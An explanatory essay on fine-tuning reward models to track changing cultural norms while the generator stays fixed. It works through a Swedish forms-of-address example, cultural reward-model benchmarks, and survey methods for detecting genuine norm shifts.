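# Updating reward models as cultural norms change while the generator stays fixed

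## What is updated, and what stays fixed?

Developers of systems that produce text or images often train two models. The generator produces the outputs, and the reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number estimating how well people would judge that output. This estimate is based on human judgements collected at a particular time. Norms, a group's shared expectations about how people should behave or speak, keep changing after collection stops. The scores then suffer from staleness, meaning they reflect what people thought proper some years ago. One proposed remedy is to collect new judgements and train the existing reward model further on them (incremental fine-tuning), while leaving the generator, usually much the larger of the two, unchanged.

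The pairing of a generator with a reward model comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Third, they optimise the language model by sampling its outputs and rating each with the reward model. In this last step, the generator is also called the policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set out the same sequence.

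### How judgements become a score

The raw material is the preference pair: two outputs for one prompt, with a label for the one that an annotator preferred. Most reward models turn such pairs into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) is the score of output A, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

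A gap of zero between the scores gives a probability of one half, and a large positive gap gives a probability near one. For a pair in which the annotator preferred A, the training loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

which is small if A already scores well above B and large if the order is wrong. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to bring down the average loss over all the pairs.

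*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the gap between two scores matters. Adding ten to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Updating a reward model therefore means changing the gaps between scores. A reply that scored 2.1 last year and 1.7 this year is not necessarily less preferred, because the scores of other replies may have fallen by as much.

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the part that predicts the next word with a layer that maps the model's final internal state to one number. They then minimise the loss on a fixed dataset, following the standard recipe that *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes. The resulting reward model reflects both the date of its preference pairs and the date of the text used to pretrain the language model. Incremental fine-tuning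 on new pairs directly addresses the age of the preference data but does less about the age of the pretraining text.

### A worked case: how Swedes came to say "du"

Sweden's change in forms of address in the 1960s and 1970s shows what a shift of norms does to these numbers. *Tilltalande tilltal?* (Norrby, Nilsson and Nyblom, 2007), an article on forms of address in Sweden and Finland, traces the history. Swedish has a familiar word for "you", *du*, and a plural one, *ni*. Unlike *vous* in French, *ni* did not become the polite form for a single person. Superiors said *ni* to people who had no title and expected their own title in return, so the word came to sound condescending, and a polite speaker had to use titles or avoid addressing the other person at all. Reformers tried for more than a century to rid *ni* of this connotation and failed. *Du* spread instead, and many workplaces adopted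 it for everyone regardless of rank. Swedes chiefly connect the change with Bror Rexed, head of the national health authority, who told his staff in 1967 that he would call all of them *du*. By the end of the 1970s, *du* was in general use.

Suppose, anachronistically and with invented numbers, that a developer in Stockholm in the early 1960s had a text generator and a reward model. Asked for a clerk's question to a director, the generator produces "Would the Director like to see the accounts?" and "Would you like to see the accounts?", the second using the informal *du*. Of the annotators, 80% prefer the title. The reward model's average loss is lowest when its predicted probability that the title is preferred matches that share, because, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, minimising this loss amounts to minimising a standard measure of the distance between the model's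 probabilities and the annotators' votes. Hence sigmoid(r(title) − r(du)) = 0.8, which gives a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about +1.39. Some years later, a new panel splits 80 to 20 for *du*, and the gap that fits its votes is about −1.39.

If the developer does nothing, the old reward model still gives the title an 80% chance of being preferred and disagrees with the new labels in four comparisons out of five. Its average loss on those labels is about 1.33, worse than the 0.69 from scoring the two forms equally. A refitted model would reach 0.50.

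Fine-tuning on the new pairs corrects it, and the arithmetic of the loss explains why the correction stops in the right place. Each pair moves the gap with a force of 1 − sigmoid(winner's score − loser's score). *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes this weight as largest for pairs with similar scores, but on its own formula the weight there is only 0.5, and it climbs towards 1 for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Those are just the pairs that a reversed norm supplies. At the start, every new label for *du* pulls with a force of 0.8 and every label for the title with 0.2. *Du* also has four times as many labels, so the total pull is 0.64 against 0.04. Once the gap reaches −1.39 the forces per label have swapped, the totals are 0.16 on both sides, and the gap settles. (This treats the gap as a free number. In a real reward model the same parameters produce the scores for every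 other output too, which is where forgetting comes in, the loss of accuracy on older judgements that still hold.)

The 80% figure leaves out how unsure people were and how much usage may have varied between groups. Norrby and colleagues cite the linguist Bengt Nordberg, who interviewed people in Eskilstuna in 1967 and 1968 and often could not tell how to address them. Annotators in those years might well have split evenly. Accounts also differ on who had ever followed the old norm. Rexed later claimed on the radio that ordinary people had always said *du* to everybody and that titles mainly worried the elite. Another scholar, Hellberg, replied that ordinary people also struggled with the question and often avoided it. Two developers could therefore have measured different gaps in the same month if one recruited annotators in a factory and the other in a ministry.

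### Two routes from the score to the output

A reward model doesn't write the system's output, so if the developer moves the gap from +1.39 to −1.39 and changes nothing else, the system keeps addressing directors exactly as before. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of how language models learn from rewards, separates strategies that update the generator's parameters from strategies that don't. An updated score can be used with either kind.

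The route that leaves the generator unchanged applies the reward model at the moment of use. The system can draw several outputs and return the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection), or use the scores to guide word choice during generation. A new reward model then takes effect at the next request. However, selection between finished outputs depends only on how the scores rank them. If the gap shrinks from +1.39 to +0.20, opinion has really changed, but the system still selects the same form until the sign changes. Once it has, selection returns *du* whenever both forms are among the candidates, regardless of what the remaining 20% prefer.

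The other option is to train the generator further, using an algorithm that raises the probability of high-scoring outputs. Users see the effect of the new norm only after that round of training ends, but the generator then doesn't need a reward model at run time. With this option, the generator stays fixed only between rounds.

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a single reward model both to select answers and to train a generator. The reward model scores behaviour in social situations from 19 cultures, where the prompt implies the relevant norm without stating it. When it chose among 16 candidate answers, average quality was 3.92 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.60 for a random choice. When it was used to train a generator of 4 billion parameters, that generator's average rose from 3.27 to 3.69. These gains don't show which method works better, because the starting points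 differ. An automatic evaluator graded the answers, and the preference pairs used to train the reward model also came from automatic scores, so the result mostly shows that either method can transfer a reward model's preferences to a system's behaviour. The evaluator did agree with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. However, the researchers trained at only one date and did not track how any norm changed.

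A more accurate reward model may not lead to better output. In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) trained a reward model to score the cultural accuracy of images, and it gives the higher score to the image that people preferred in about 83% of pairs. They state that they did not fine-tune an image generator with it, so it is still unknown whether doing so would produce better images.

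Some systems have no separate reward model to update. Wu notes that direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF, fine-tunes the generator on preference pairs without one, so a developer who relies on it alone has to train new judgements into the generator itself. Developers can also pair a frozen generator with a different kind of small model. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) describes a separately trained model that spells out the norms relevant to a situation and passes them to the generator as part of the prompt.

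### Norms, facts and words

Annotators may reverse a preference because a norm has changed, because the facts have changed, or because a word has changed meaning. The norm changed in the case of the clerk's question to the director, where a form that had been rude became ordinary.

Cultural knowledge, by contrast, consists of facts about a group's practices, objects and language, which people can state without approving of them. The correct answer to "How do people in a Swedish office address their director?" changed between 1960 and 1980, and in 1980 even an elderly annotator who detested *du* would have had to mark the old answer wrong. Chang and Chen give an example from images, in which an annotator rejected a picture of feijoada, a Brazilian stew, partly because it seemed to contain green peas, when the dish is made with black beans. That is a factual error about the dish, and a change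 in norms would not correct it.

The meaning of *ni* later changed. A 1958 study had reported that the word sounded unpleasant, but secondary-school pupils surveyed in the mid-1980s generally heard it as polite. Eleven years later, Norrby got a similar answer from comparable pupils, who thought it useful mainly for older strangers. The expectation of courtesy to strangers need not have changed at all; the word no longer sounded insulting to people too young to remember when it did. What people report may also differ from what they do. Norrby and colleagues mention two studies from the 2000s in which *ni* was almost absent, one of students who completed an imaginary service conversation and one of shop assistants dealing with customers.

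A preference pair does not distinguish these cases, because its label records only which output won, not why. The developer should still respond to them differently. A reward model can penalize an outdated fact, but the generator needs a source for the correct one. A word that has changed its meaning affects the score of every output that contains it, on any subject. A changed norm may hold only in one group. Swedish speakers in Finland did not hear *ni* as impolite, and *du* never took over there as it did in Sweden. A single gap for "Swedish" would have been wrong for either Finland or Sweden.

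### Why the reward model may be cheaper to change

In InstructGPT, an old example, the largest generator had 175 billion parameters. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the reward model had 6 billion and needed only one pass over 33,000 sequences to train, while the reinforcement learning that followed took 256,000 episodes. Reinforcement learning therefore used about eight times as many samples and a model up to 29 times as large, and the generator had to generate each sample before training on it.

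Recent cultural reward models are also small. Yuan and colleagues trained one with 0.6 billion parameters and another with 4 billion. Both were better at choosing among candidate answers than general-purpose reward models with up to 70 billion parameters, though the smaller one led only slightly on the team's own test. Chang and Chen adjusted about 7% of the parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model, using roughly 2,300 image pairs, and they list one consumer graphics card as their hardware.

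Keeping the generator fixed saves little computation. Training the InstructGPT reward model and running the reinforcement learning together took about 0.2% of the computation used for the original pre-training, and a fixed generator avoids only part of that. A better reason to leave the generator alone may be that changing its parameters can alter its behaviour on any subject, including coding and arithmetic, and the developer then has to retest all of it. Collecting new human judgements costs the same whichever model is trained on them. Using the reward model to select among the generator's outputs adds computation to every request, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide* reports that larger reward models generally cope better with material unlike their training data, which is a reason not to make them as small as possible.

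### What the proposal needs

Under the proposal, when opinion changes in the Swedish case, the developer would ask a new panel, fine-tune the reward model until the gap is near −1.39, and use the new scores to change what users receive from the existing generator. Leaving the scores alone would hold users to the manners of the early 1960s, a small instance of what critics call value lock-in.

For this to work, the panel must consist of people whose norms are in question, and its votes must reflect a change in those norms rather than just a change in who was asked. The reward model must learn the reversal about *du* without losing what it already scores correctly, such as the difference between a courteous refusal and a curt one. The generator must also be able to produce what the new judgements favour, because the reward model can only rank the drafts it gets. If the generator learned to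 write from the business letters of 1955, it may address a director as *du* only once in ten thousand drafts.

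## How well do reward models judge cultural norms today?

Fine-tuning starts from what a reward model has already learned. If a model can't tell a Thai custom from a Mexican one, it has no judgement about Thailand to update and must first learn the basics from new preference pairs. Two benchmarks published in 2025, one for text and one for images, give some indication of how much reward models have learned about cultural norms. Both provide only indirect evidence about updating, because the researchers fixed the correct answers at one date.

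### Where the correct answers come from

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 questions in ten languages. Each question has four answers, one of which counts as correct, and a reward model passes if it rates that one highest. Guessing would score 25%. The questions cover customs, values, idioms and safety, which here mostly means toxic language. Some of the questions on customs are based on the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website about other countries' ways of life, and those on values are based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll.

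Language models wrote both the correct and the wrong answers. For a correct answer, the researchers gave a strong model the question and a reference text about the right culture. For a wrong one, they supplied a text about another culture, so a model might answer a question about China using a text on American or Mexican practice. An answer's label therefore depends on which text the model was given, and people only checked a sample afterwards. According to the paper's main text, they agreed more than 80% of the time. The appendix gives 81% for the wrong answers but only 72% for whether the correct answers were culturally appropriate. The checkers were students who first read the reference texts to learn about the culture, so their agreement mainly shows that the answers match the texts.

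*CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) tested four image generators on 983 prompts about ten countries. Three people rated each of the 3,637 resulting images. All the raters were born in the country concerned and had spent most of their childhood there. They judged whether an image showed what the prompt stated, and also what someone from the country would take for granted, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. In 44% of ratings, they marked something as missing or wrong. A language model wrote these prompts too, again from the Cultural Atlas, but three local people reviewed each one, and the researchers kept only those that at least two recognised.

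### How accurate the models are

The best model on CARB, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, picked the correct answer 76.5% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 75.9% of the time. Both are general language models that compare the four answers in writing and name a winner, unlike the reward models described so far. Zhang and colleagues call models used this way generative reward models, and seven of the top ten were of this type. The best model that gives each answer a number, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 73.0%. The ranking covers models released up to mid-2025, so newer language models may well do better.

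Scores varied widely around these averages. The highest score was 85.3% for German but only 70.4% for Arabic. The leading models did well on safety and worst on values. Questions on values come closer to norms than questions on customs, which largely test cultural knowledge, such as what a visitor should do before entering a Japanese home. Reward models therefore seem weakest on the judgements that an update would most need to get right.

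It is hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from the models themselves. The researchers removed questions that two older models both answered correctly, which lowers every model's score. Some labels also look arbitrary. One English question is about the politest way to turn down a colleague's after-work invitation. The correct answer and one of the wrong answers both thank the colleague, but the correct one mentions other commitments and hopes to come another time, while the wrong one regrets not being able to make it and suggests maybe next time. Plenty of English speakers would rate such answers about equally, yet Zhang and colleagues treat it as a weakness when generative reward models do so.

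CARB scores give some indication of how useful a reward model is to a frozen generator. The researchers had 20 reward models each choose among 16 answers, using four generators and three tests of cultural knowledge. The rank correlation between the reward models' CARB rankings and the quality of the answers they chose ranged from 0.34 to 0.83, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For a general-purpose benchmark translated into many languages, the range was 0.02 to 0.41.

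Much of this correlation comes from a few poor reward models. In the published ranks for one generator, Google's Gemma 2 9B, the correlation on one test is 0.77 across all 20 reward models but only about 0.36 without the six lowest. On another test, it drops from 0.83 to about 0.57. A developer could use CARB to rule out a bad reward model, but it is less reliable for choosing between two decent ones.

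For images, the cultural reward model that Chang and Chen trained on pairs from CulturalFrames ranked 83.49% of test pairs correctly. VQAScore, a larger general-purpose model that estimates whether an image matches its prompt, reached 76.83%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 72.54%. Chang and Chen tested on roughly 500 pairs, about 15% of the 3,323 they had, so the sampling error on their model's score is about three percentage points either way. They acknowledge that part of its lead may come from training on pairs from the same collection, which the other two models had not done.

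The new model is also faster, scoring an image in 0.21 seconds compared with 2.82 for VQAScore. Choosing among 16 candidates would therefore take about 3 seconds instead of 45. Chang and Chen did not test whether selecting images this way yields better ones.

### What the scores respond to

A reward model can judge an answer correctly for reasons unrelated to culture. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues altered correct answers in four ways and measured how much the scores changed. One answer describes Chinese people as valuing harmony within the group. Reversing its content, so that it describes them as individualists, should lower the score sharply. Replacing "Chinese people" with "people", translating the answer into Spanish, or rewording it while keeping the meaning should have little effect.

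Only three of the ten models in this test behaved as hoped. The other seven models' scores changed more in response to the surface changes than to the reversal of content. For generative models, the researchers measured the probability that the model would produce the answer, which is an indirect measure of its judgment. If scores depend mostly on the word "Chinese" or on the language of the answer, fine-tuning on new pairs may just teach the model another surface cue.

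The test also has problems. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing the cultural label can make an answer less clear. They also expect a translated answer to lose points, because reward models usually train on questions and answers in the same language, but they regard this as a weakness that a robust model should overcome. Rewording is harder to defend. The test treats it as harmless because the meaning stays the same, but in the Stockholm example the two versions of the clerk's question had the same meaning, and the norm was entirely about the wording. A reward model trained to ignore rephrasing might also ignore the difference between *du* and a title.

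Even the better reward models scored the same answers inconsistently when the researchers translated them into ten languages. One built on a Chinese language model was most consistent when the question was in Chinese, while two built on American models favoured English. The researchers suspect that the cause is the mix of languages in the pretraining text, which fine-tuning on a few thousand preference pairs would not change.

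A reward model could also beat chance on CulturalFrames just by recognising the style of OpenAI's GPT-Image. The dataset generally has one image per generator for each prompt, so a pair compares two generators, and raters liked some generators much more than others. On a scale from 0 to 1 for matching the prompt, Nayak and colleagues report averages of 0.85 for GPT-Image and 0.63 for Flux, an open model. Chang and Chen did not report a test that would rule out this shortcut.

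They tested the effect of a fixed instruction, placed before every prompt, that tells the model to look for authentic local objects and norms. Without it, accuracy fell from 83.49% to 74.68%, below VQAScore's. They removed the instruction only after training the model with it, so the drop shows that the finished model relies on the instruction but not how well a model trained without one would have done.

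### How much training helps

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve generative reward models, with a method they call Think-as-Locals. Before choosing between two answers, the model writes down criteria that a person from the culture might apply, gives each a weight and assesses both answers against them. Training then rewards the model in two ways. It earns +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one. It also earns a reward for useful criteria, which in simplified form is

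criteria reward = log p(right verdict, given the criteria) − log p(right verdict, without them),

where p is the probability that the model itself assigns. If writing the criteria raises the probability of the right verdict from 0.5 to 0.9, this reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. For each question the model produces eight judgements, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

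Accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB rose for every model they tried:

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.6 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.4 | 84.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 58.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 42.7 | 49.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.1 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain probably comes from the training data rather than the written criteria. When the researchers retrained RM-R1, an existing reward model the same size as the smallest Qwen, on their data, its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 75.5%, about three points below Think-as-Locals. Of the roughly 34,700 training pairs, 15,459 were samples held back while building CARB, so much of the training data was similar to the test.

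No one from the cultures concerned checked the criteria either. The reward depends only on whether the criteria make the model more confident in the labelled answer, so a wrong label would lead to a reward for a wrong criterion. In the paper's example, which asks whether guests in China arrive on time, the untrained model chose the answer that they come slightly late, and the trained model correctly chose punctuality. But the trained model's criteria were accuracy (60%), relevance (30%) and completeness (10%), which would fit a question about any country or topic. More specific criteria could help with updating, because a developer could see which norm the model was applying and notice that it was out of date.

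Still, these results are fairly encouraging for updating reward models. One round of training on a modest number of pairs greatly improved cultural judgement, and the smallest Qwen also improved slightly on the general-purpose benchmark, from 77.1% to 80.4%. About a fifth of the training pairs covered general subjects, which may have helped.

Nayak and colleagues found that training a reward model on human judgements of images can help even when the data doesn't focus on culture. UnifiedReward, which was trained this way, had a correlation of 0.31 with their raters' scores for matching the prompt, compared with 0.17 for the model it was built on. Yuan and colleagues' small cultural reward models were better at choosing answers than much larger general ones, which also suggests that the right training data can make up for a model's smaller size.

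How much of the model has to change is less clear. The 7% of parameters that Chang and Chen trained included the layer that passes image features to the language model. Freezing that layer as well left fewer parameters to train, but accuracy fell to 77.43%.

In all these experiments, though, the researchers were mostly teaching models things they hadn't learned before. They did not train a model to reverse a judgement that was correct when the model learned it but became outdated when opinion changed.

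### Whose norms does a country label cover?

Both benchmarks sort people into large groups. Zhang and colleagues group them by language, so their "Arabic" culture combines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan, and their "Spanish" one combines Spain and Mexico. By that method, Swedish speakers in Sweden and Finland would share one set of norms, although they disagreed about *ni*. Nayak and colleagues group people by country, reasoning that people in a country share much everyday knowledge. They acknowledge that this can overlook minorities and diasporas. Chang and Chen use the same ten countries and describe them as contexts for evaluation rather than fixed identities.

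Raters in CulturalFrames often disagreed with others from their own country, although country is a practical unit for recruiting them. Their agreement on the overall score was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On how well images matched their prompts, the correlation between one rater's scores and another's was 0.38, and UnifiedReward's 0.31 looks less poor beside that figure. A reward model that outputs one number per image can't match three people who disagree, and beyond a certain point higher accuracy means agreeing more often with the majority. Nayak and colleagues say they deliberately recruited many different raters, which tends to lower agreement.

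Some of the disagreement is related to age and sex. In Japan, raters aged 18 to 24 gave images an average of 0.69 for matching the prompt, and those over 45 gave 0.57. In Chile, women gave 0.80 and men 0.68, while raters over 45 gave 0.45. That last figure is weak evidence, because Chile had only 35 raters, with an average age of 31, so few could have been over 45. The Japanese difference might mean that expectations are changing between generations, that people become stricter as they get older, or that older raters are less forgiving of computer-generated pictures. Ratings from one year can't distinguish between these explanations.

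Men were a large majority of the Chilean raters and a minority of the Chinese ones. If a second Chilean panel had more women, average scores could rise without any Chilean changing their mind, and a reward model fine-tuned on the new ratings would learn the difference as if it were a change in norms.

Chang and Chen dealt with disagreement partly by dropping about 9% of their pairs because the two images had similar human scores, reasoning that such pairs are ambiguous and would make training noisier. This is sensible for teaching clear distinctions, but it removes the evidence that a norm is changing. If Swedish annotators in 1967 had split evenly between *du* and the title, the filter would have deleted the pair in the years when the developer most needed to see it. Chang and Chen say that their results may not carry over to subtle cases or ones where people disagree.

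### Accuracy at one date

The age of the source material also limits what these benchmarks can measure. One Cultural Atlas entry that Nayak and colleagues reproduce reports a change under way in Iran, where many younger people have withdrawn from religion because of its politicisation. The language model wrote two image prompts from this entry, one of an Iranian family praying together at home and one of an elderly man praying in a quiet mosque. Apart from the man's age, neither prompt reflects the change. A reward model trained on ratings of such images would learn what prayer in Iran should look like, but not that fewer young people take part.

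CARB's wrong answers describe other cultures, so a reward model can do well by distinguishing China from Mexico. Distinguishing China today from China twenty years ago is a separate skill, and testing it would require wrong answers that used to be right. A model with detailed but outdated knowledge of a country could score high on CARB as long as the outdated norms differed enough from those of other countries.

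Repeating a benchmark with fresh labels might not reveal the problem either, if the developer looks only at overall accuracy. Suppose people reversed their preferences on 10 of the roughly 500 pairs in Chang and Chen's test set, and the reward model had ranked all 10 correctly before. Its accuracy would fall from about 83.5% to 81.5%. That drop is smaller than the sampling error, even though the model would now be wrong about every norm that had changed.

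## How can a developer tell that norms have moved?

Overall accuracy can stay high even when a norm has reversed, so a developer has to ask people the same questions again, in the same words, and compare the answers to each question separately. Pollsters have done this for decades, and their results give some idea of how often a reward model needs checking.

### How fast norms move

The General Social Survey's *homosex* item, named after its label in the data, comes from a long-running survey of American adults. It asks whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. The answers hardly moved between 1973 and 1990. Then the share choosing "always wrong" fell from 75% to 66% between 1991 and 1993, and over the next three decades it fell by more than half again. (These are percentages of the raw counts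 of people who gave an opinion, without the survey's weights.)

Opinion can also reverse. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) shows that support for legal same-sex marriage rose to a peak in 2022 and 2023 and then fell. New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority has surveyed the public about offensive words since 1999, most recently in *Language that may offend in broadcasting* (2025). The share of people who called one blasphemous oath totally unacceptable on air fell quickly and then rose, while opinion on the F-word changed little.

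| Question | Earliest | In between | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations "always wrong" (US) | 73% (1973) | 76% (1990) | 29% (2022) |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal (US) | 27% (1996) | 71% (2022) | 65% (2026) |
| Blasphemous oath totally unacceptable (New Zealand) | 64% (2013) | 46% (2021) | 53% (2025) |
| F-word totally unacceptable (New Zealand) | 43% (2013) | 37% (2021) | 38% (2025) |

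A developer who had extended the 2013–2021 trend for the oath would have expected about 37% in 2025, but the actual figure was 53%. Past rates of change are a poor basis for deciding when to update, so the developer has to keep measuring.

Everyday manners mostly seem to change slowly. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) compares people's ratings of how appropriate twelve behaviours are in ten situations, on a scale of 1 to 6, with ratings from a study about 20 years older. Averaged over 22 societies, the rating for crying rose by 0.56 points, the rating for flirting fell by 0.34, and the ratings for singing and bargaining did not change. The changes for bargaining varied much more between societies, though, so the average may hide countries that moved in opposite directions. The Swedish switch to *du*,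 which took little more than a decade, was fast by comparison.

### Does falling accuracy mean that norms have changed?

Developers of hate-speech classifiers, which also learn from human judgements, have long dealt with ageing labels. *HALTT* (2026), which presents a dictionary of hateful words covering more than a century, reports that earlier studies found sharp drops in performance on texts written long before or after the training data. Recent results suggest that much of such a drop can have causes other than changing norms.

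*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. It measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model flags most hateful posts and few others. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on posts from 2022. Its training data ran to October 2023, later than any of the posts, so the drop may not be due to the model being out of date.

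The mix of posts had also changed, which explains most of the apparent decay. One small model in the comparison never correctly flagged a hateful post, and its F1 on harmless posts was 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022. If it called every post harmless, these scores imply that about half the posts were hateful in 2017 and only 29% in 2022. With those shares, GPT-4o caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, but wrongly flagged 31% of harmless posts in 2017 and 36% in 2022. If both rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, its F1 on hateful posts would still have fallen to about 0.63, because a larger share of flagged posts are false alarms when fewer posts are hateful.

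Di Bonaventura and colleagues say they did not try to separate shifts in meaning, topic and norms in these posts. In their other experiment, they isolated vocabulary by replacing one word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined word or usage, keeping the meaning the same. GPT-4o's verdict changed for 9% of the sentences. No norm had moved, so a developer who saw only the verdicts could have mistaken the effect of unfamiliar words for a change in what people find hateful.

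In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) compiled 10,000 Persian tweets, 1,000 from each year from 2013 to 2022. Three native speakers labelled all of them under one set of guidelines, which held the norm fixed. A model trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 had an F1 of 0.88 on tweets from 2022 but only 0.58 on those from 2013. A model trained on all ten years also did far worse on 2013 (0.64) than on 2022 (0.90), as did GPT-5 without any training on these tweets (0.60 and 0.91). The early tweets were harder for every model, perhaps partly because their vocabulary was more varied. The age of the training data explains perhaps six points of the first model's thirty-point gap.

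A drop in accuracy on new text is still a useful warning that something has changed. To find out whether norms have changed, the developer needs to have people judge the same text at different dates.

### Asking the same people twice

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used that design over a short period. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 such choices, including six that appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They changed their answers more often on the hardest choices, which had the most considerations on each side, than on the easiest.

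The researchers also trained a small preference model for each person on one session's answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and tested it on later sessions. For the 153 people whose answers and apparent criteria were both unstable, errors rose with time since training in three of four tests. This resembles a reward model going out of date, but two weeks is too short for a society's norms to move much, so the result mainly concerns individuals who were inconsistent or still making up their minds. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) also covers hate speech judges who change over time, but its experts are simulated, with accuracy curves chosen as test cases.

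The kidney study gives developers a rough idea of how much change to expect when no norm has moved. If someone randomly departs from their usual answer 10% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). So if returning annotators reverse nearly a fifth of their votes, that alone is not evidence of a new norm. The developer should check whether more of them switch in one direction than in the other.

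### Four explanations for a changed label

Suppose the developer in Stockholm asks about the clerk's question again, and the share preferring *du* has risen from 50% to 56%. People may have changed their minds, perhaps partly because of AI systems. The population may have changed as older Swedes died and younger ones came of age. The developer may have recruited different annotators or given them different instructions. Or the rise may be due to chance.

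Turnover among annotators can produce a rise of this size by itself. In Gallup's 2026 figures, 87% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans favour legal same-sex marriage. If Democrats replaced 12 Republicans in a pool of 100 annotators, support in the pool would rise by six points (0.12 × 50).

To guard against this, the developer needs a stable sampling frame, which is a fixed definition of the population that annotators represent, and needs to recruit or weight each wave to match that population's make-up. Verian, the company that ran the New Zealand survey, set quotas and weighted the answers by age, gender, region and ethnicity. It did not weight them by religion, and 84% of Christians object to the blasphemous oath. If the 2025 panel included more Christians than the 2021 panel, some of the seven-point rise would come from who was recruited.

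When the population changes, the sampling frame should change with it, because the group's norm has moved. To see how much of the difference in answers comes from the changed population, a developer can weight the new answers to the old population's make-up, then to the new one's, and compare the results.

Changes in procedure are harder to correct afterwards. In the General Social Survey, "always wrong" dropped from 33% in 2018 to 27% in 2021. The 2021 counts are also the first to include the category "skipped on web", so some people had begun to answer on a screen, where they may answer a sensitive question differently. In New Zealand, tolerance of strong language grew for reality television but fell in the other 11 settings. Verian had removed the example programmes from its descriptions of the settings, so people may have pictured different shows. A developer who has to change the instructions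 can give half the annotators the old version for one wave and measure the effect.

Returning annotators help show whether people have changed their minds or the population has changed. If their answers shift towards *du* about as much as a fresh sample's do, people have probably changed their minds. If their answers stay the same while those of properly weighted fresh samples shift, it is more likely that younger people have replaced older ones. A panel made up only of returning annotators would miss that replacement.

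Returning annotators have other drawbacks. Of the 1,410 people who took part in the kidney study, fewer than a third gave valid answers in three or more sessions, and those who stay on for years may be unusual. Some participants also relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues could not tell whether these participants were tired or had worked out what they thought. A developer who includes both returning and new annotators in every wave can compare the two groups.

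### How many judgements are enough?

The role of chance depends on the number of judgements. For two independent waves with shares p₁ and p₂ and n judgements each,

standard error of the difference = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

With 1,000 independent judgements per wave, the standard error for a move from 50% to 56% is 2.2 percentage points, so the move is about 2.7 standard errors. If opinion hasn't changed, a difference of more than two standard errors still appears about one time in twenty. With 200 judgements per wave, the standard error is 5.0 points, and the same move is only about 1.2 standard errors. A developer who looks for differences of more than two standard errors would detect a real six-point move about three times in four with 1,000 judgements per wave, and less than one time in four with 200.

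The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, and judgements by one person aren't. Someone who dislikes *du* will vote against it in letter after letter. If each annotator judges m pairs, and two judgements by the same annotator have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of judgements = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 50 annotators judge 20 pairs each, and judgements by the same annotator have a correlation of 0.2, the developer can detect about as much with these 1,000 judgements as with 1,000 / 4.8, or about 208, independent ones. Having more people judge fewer pairs each would be better.

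Using the same annotators in both waves recovers some of the lost precision, because their stable differences of opinion cancel out. Suppose 200 people judge the clerk's question in both waves, and 26 switch to *du* while 14 switch away from it. The net change is 12 people, or six percentage points, with a standard error of about √(26 + 14), or 6.3 people. The change is therefore 1.9 standard errors, compared with 1.2 for two separate samples of 200.

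The Advertising Standards Authority's *Acceptability of words in broadcasting* gives the 2021 New Zealand sample as 1,505 adults, and the 2025 sample was 1,501. If nearly everyone knew the words and the samples were random, the oath's rise from 46% to 53% is about 3.8 standard errors, and the F-word's rise from 37% to 38% is about 0.6. Chance is unlikely to explain the oath's rise, but a different mix of respondents still could.

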